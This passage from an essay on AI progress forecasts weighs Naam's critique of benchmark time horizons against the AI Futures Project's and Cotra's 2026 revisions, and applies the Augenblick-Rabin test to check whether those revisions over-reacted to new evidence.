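That September, OpenAI had published its AI's monthly success rates on its researchers' tasks from January to July, broken down by task length. Google released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI extended its series in November using an updated method. Naam used these results in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and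 faulty tools.

Benchmark scores suggest that newer models can handle much longer tasks than Naam's figures indicate. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent time horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending that rule to newer models gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times Naam's figure, and a horizon for Google that is 41 times his figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

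Part of this gap arises because METR times people with general programming skill, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that both METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had already warned about this. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 10 leaves a 3.3-fold gap, which is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months of progress at four months per doubling.

As Naam points out, even a hundredfold gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is only about seven doublings. If both improved at the same rate, AI would reach every milestone a little over two years later than the benchmarks suggest. The delay would be welcome, but it wouldn't refute the forecast of an intelligence explosion.

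The case against the forecasts therefore depends on the growth rate. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about 7.2 doublings, which is less than two and a half years if each doubling takes four months and nearly five years if each takes eight. If the slower growth that Naam found at OpenAI between June and October continues, the benchmark forecasts will become less accurate every month.

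Four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a lasting trend. Researchers may also give AI messier tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of a given length. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of real tasks.

Lifland and colleagues could also reply that they had stopped relying mainly on time horizons by August, and that their November revision started from the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR measured that pace on well-specified tests, so Naam's objection to tidy benchmarks still applies.

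Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, arguing that some of it was the company catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much came from AI. METR was confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but it was guessing when it attributed 80 percent to AI. If the share were 40 percent, the factor would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the model would have been much less wrong.

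Sceptics need a trigger too. Someone who shares Naam's view could agree now to reconsider it if OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real tasks doubles every four months for a year, which would bring it to a little over two hours.

### Planned indicators and striking reports

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

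She had seen METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already half of 24 hours early in the year. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and steady growth from there to 24 hours in December would have reached only about seven hours in February, when Opus 4.6 came out. METR's 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone couldn't show that she was wrong, and she didn't take the exact number literally. But because she had published a forecast with a range, readers could see what had changed her mind and judge whether it should have.

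| Revision in 2026 | Main prompt | Had the forecaster named it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, March | METR's reading for Opus 4.6 | Yes, with a numerical forecast |
| AI Futures Project, April | Faster growth in time horizons | Yes, as the model's main input |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon, April | Opus 4.6 impressed him | No |
| AI Futures Project, August | New methods, and the pace relative to *AI 2027* | Only the scenario's predictions |
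| AI Futures Project, November | METR's report on Anthropic | The model predicted the speed-up, but the group had set no threshold |

In the November case, the group came close to having a proper trigger. The model already gave a probability for every possible speed-up, so in August the group could have promised to reopen it if a credible estimate fell outside the central 90 percent. Any forecaster with a simulation can set thresholds this way with little extra work, though some false alarms are likely. With ten independent indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off 65 percent of the time even if the model is right.

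A trigger might also have led forecasters to revise sooner. Zvi was surprised that METR's finding surprised so many people, since Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. In a later post, he told forecasters, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He thought many of them were now correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying.

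Forecasters had some reason to wait for METR, because a company's estimate of its own progress may be mistaken or self-serving. But weak evidence should still move a forecaster a little. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance that research has sped up sharply, and Anthropic's statement is twice as likely if it has than if it hasn't. She should go to 18 percent in September. If METR's report is then 3.5 times as likely if research has sped up sharply, she should go to 44 percent in November. This calculation treats the two sources as independent, which overstates their combined weight, since both used Anthropic's data. A forecaster who ignores the first statement and then accepts both at once jumps from 10 to 44 percent, which makes the whole change appear to come from METR's report.

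The report's influence also makes the revisions less independent than they look, so an outsider should count those it prompted as roughly one piece of evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm in what it described as a small world of nonprofits. One sceptic complained that the redacted report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

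### Testing for over-reaction

Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in response to the new evidence. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were going too far, and he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Earlier in the year, a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had asked how volatile the group's forecasts were and whether a big swing could come with little warning.

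The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It adds up the squares of a forecaster's changes in probability. If she starts at p and follows an event until it happens or fails to happen, then for a calibrated forecaster

average sum of squared changes = p(1 − p).

From a start of 50 percent, the sum should average 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

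To see why, let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total change in her forecast, X − p, is the sum of her individual changes. If she is calibrated, nobody can predict a later change from an earlier one, so when we square this sum, the products of different changes average out to zero. The squared changes therefore add up, on average, to the average of (X − p)², which is p(1 − p).

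Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 percent, gets one piece of evidence that should move her to either 70 or 30 percent with equal probability, and then learns the outcome. If the evidence is good news, a calibrated forecaster's first change is 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared. Her last change is 0.3 in 70 percent of cases and 0.7 in the other 30 percent, so its square averages 0.21, and the two squares add up to 0.25 on average. The total is the same if the evidence is bad news.

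| Response to evidence that justifies 70 or 30 percent | Average sum |
|---|---|
| Moves to 60 or 40 (too little) | 0.23 |
| Moves to 70 or 30 (calibrated) | 0.25 |
| Moves to 90 or 10 (too much) | 0.41 |

In this example, the test detects over-reaction much better than under-reaction. It is also good at detecting forecasters who keep changing their minds. A forecaster who goes from 50 to 80 percent and back twice before the outcome adds 0.36 from the swings alone. Some AI forecasters may do this without any new evidence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter gave his medians, looked more closely at his numbers, and then said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

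Nobody can yet apply the test fully to the November revisions, because the last and often largest change, to 0 or 100 percent, hasn't happened. Suppose Kokotajlo went from 50 to 85 percent on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The square of that change is about 0.12. His total would then be about 0.15 if the system arrived in time and about 0.85 if it didn't. A version of the test for unfinished records compares the sum of the squared changes with the fall in p(1 − p) so far. But for a single change from 50 percent, the two are always equal, so this version can't be used to distinguish a wise revision from a rash one.

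The formula also describes an average over many forecasts. A calibrated forecaster can easily get 0.85 on a single forecast by bad luck. Weather forecasters can average over thousands of days, but most AI milestones will happen only once. A surprise about one milestone will also affect forecasts of the others.

The published records make the test even harder. The AI Futures Project has mostly reported median dates, but the test requires the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. The project has also shifted its main focus from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Its forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, so some will never resolve if governments slow progress.

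The direction of the revisions is a cruder check. All three in 2026 moved towards earlier dates. The group may have reacted too slowly each time, but if earlier and later revisions were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The group could keep a better record by publishing its probability that the same milestone, under the same definition, will be reached before 2029 at each of its planned quarterly updates.
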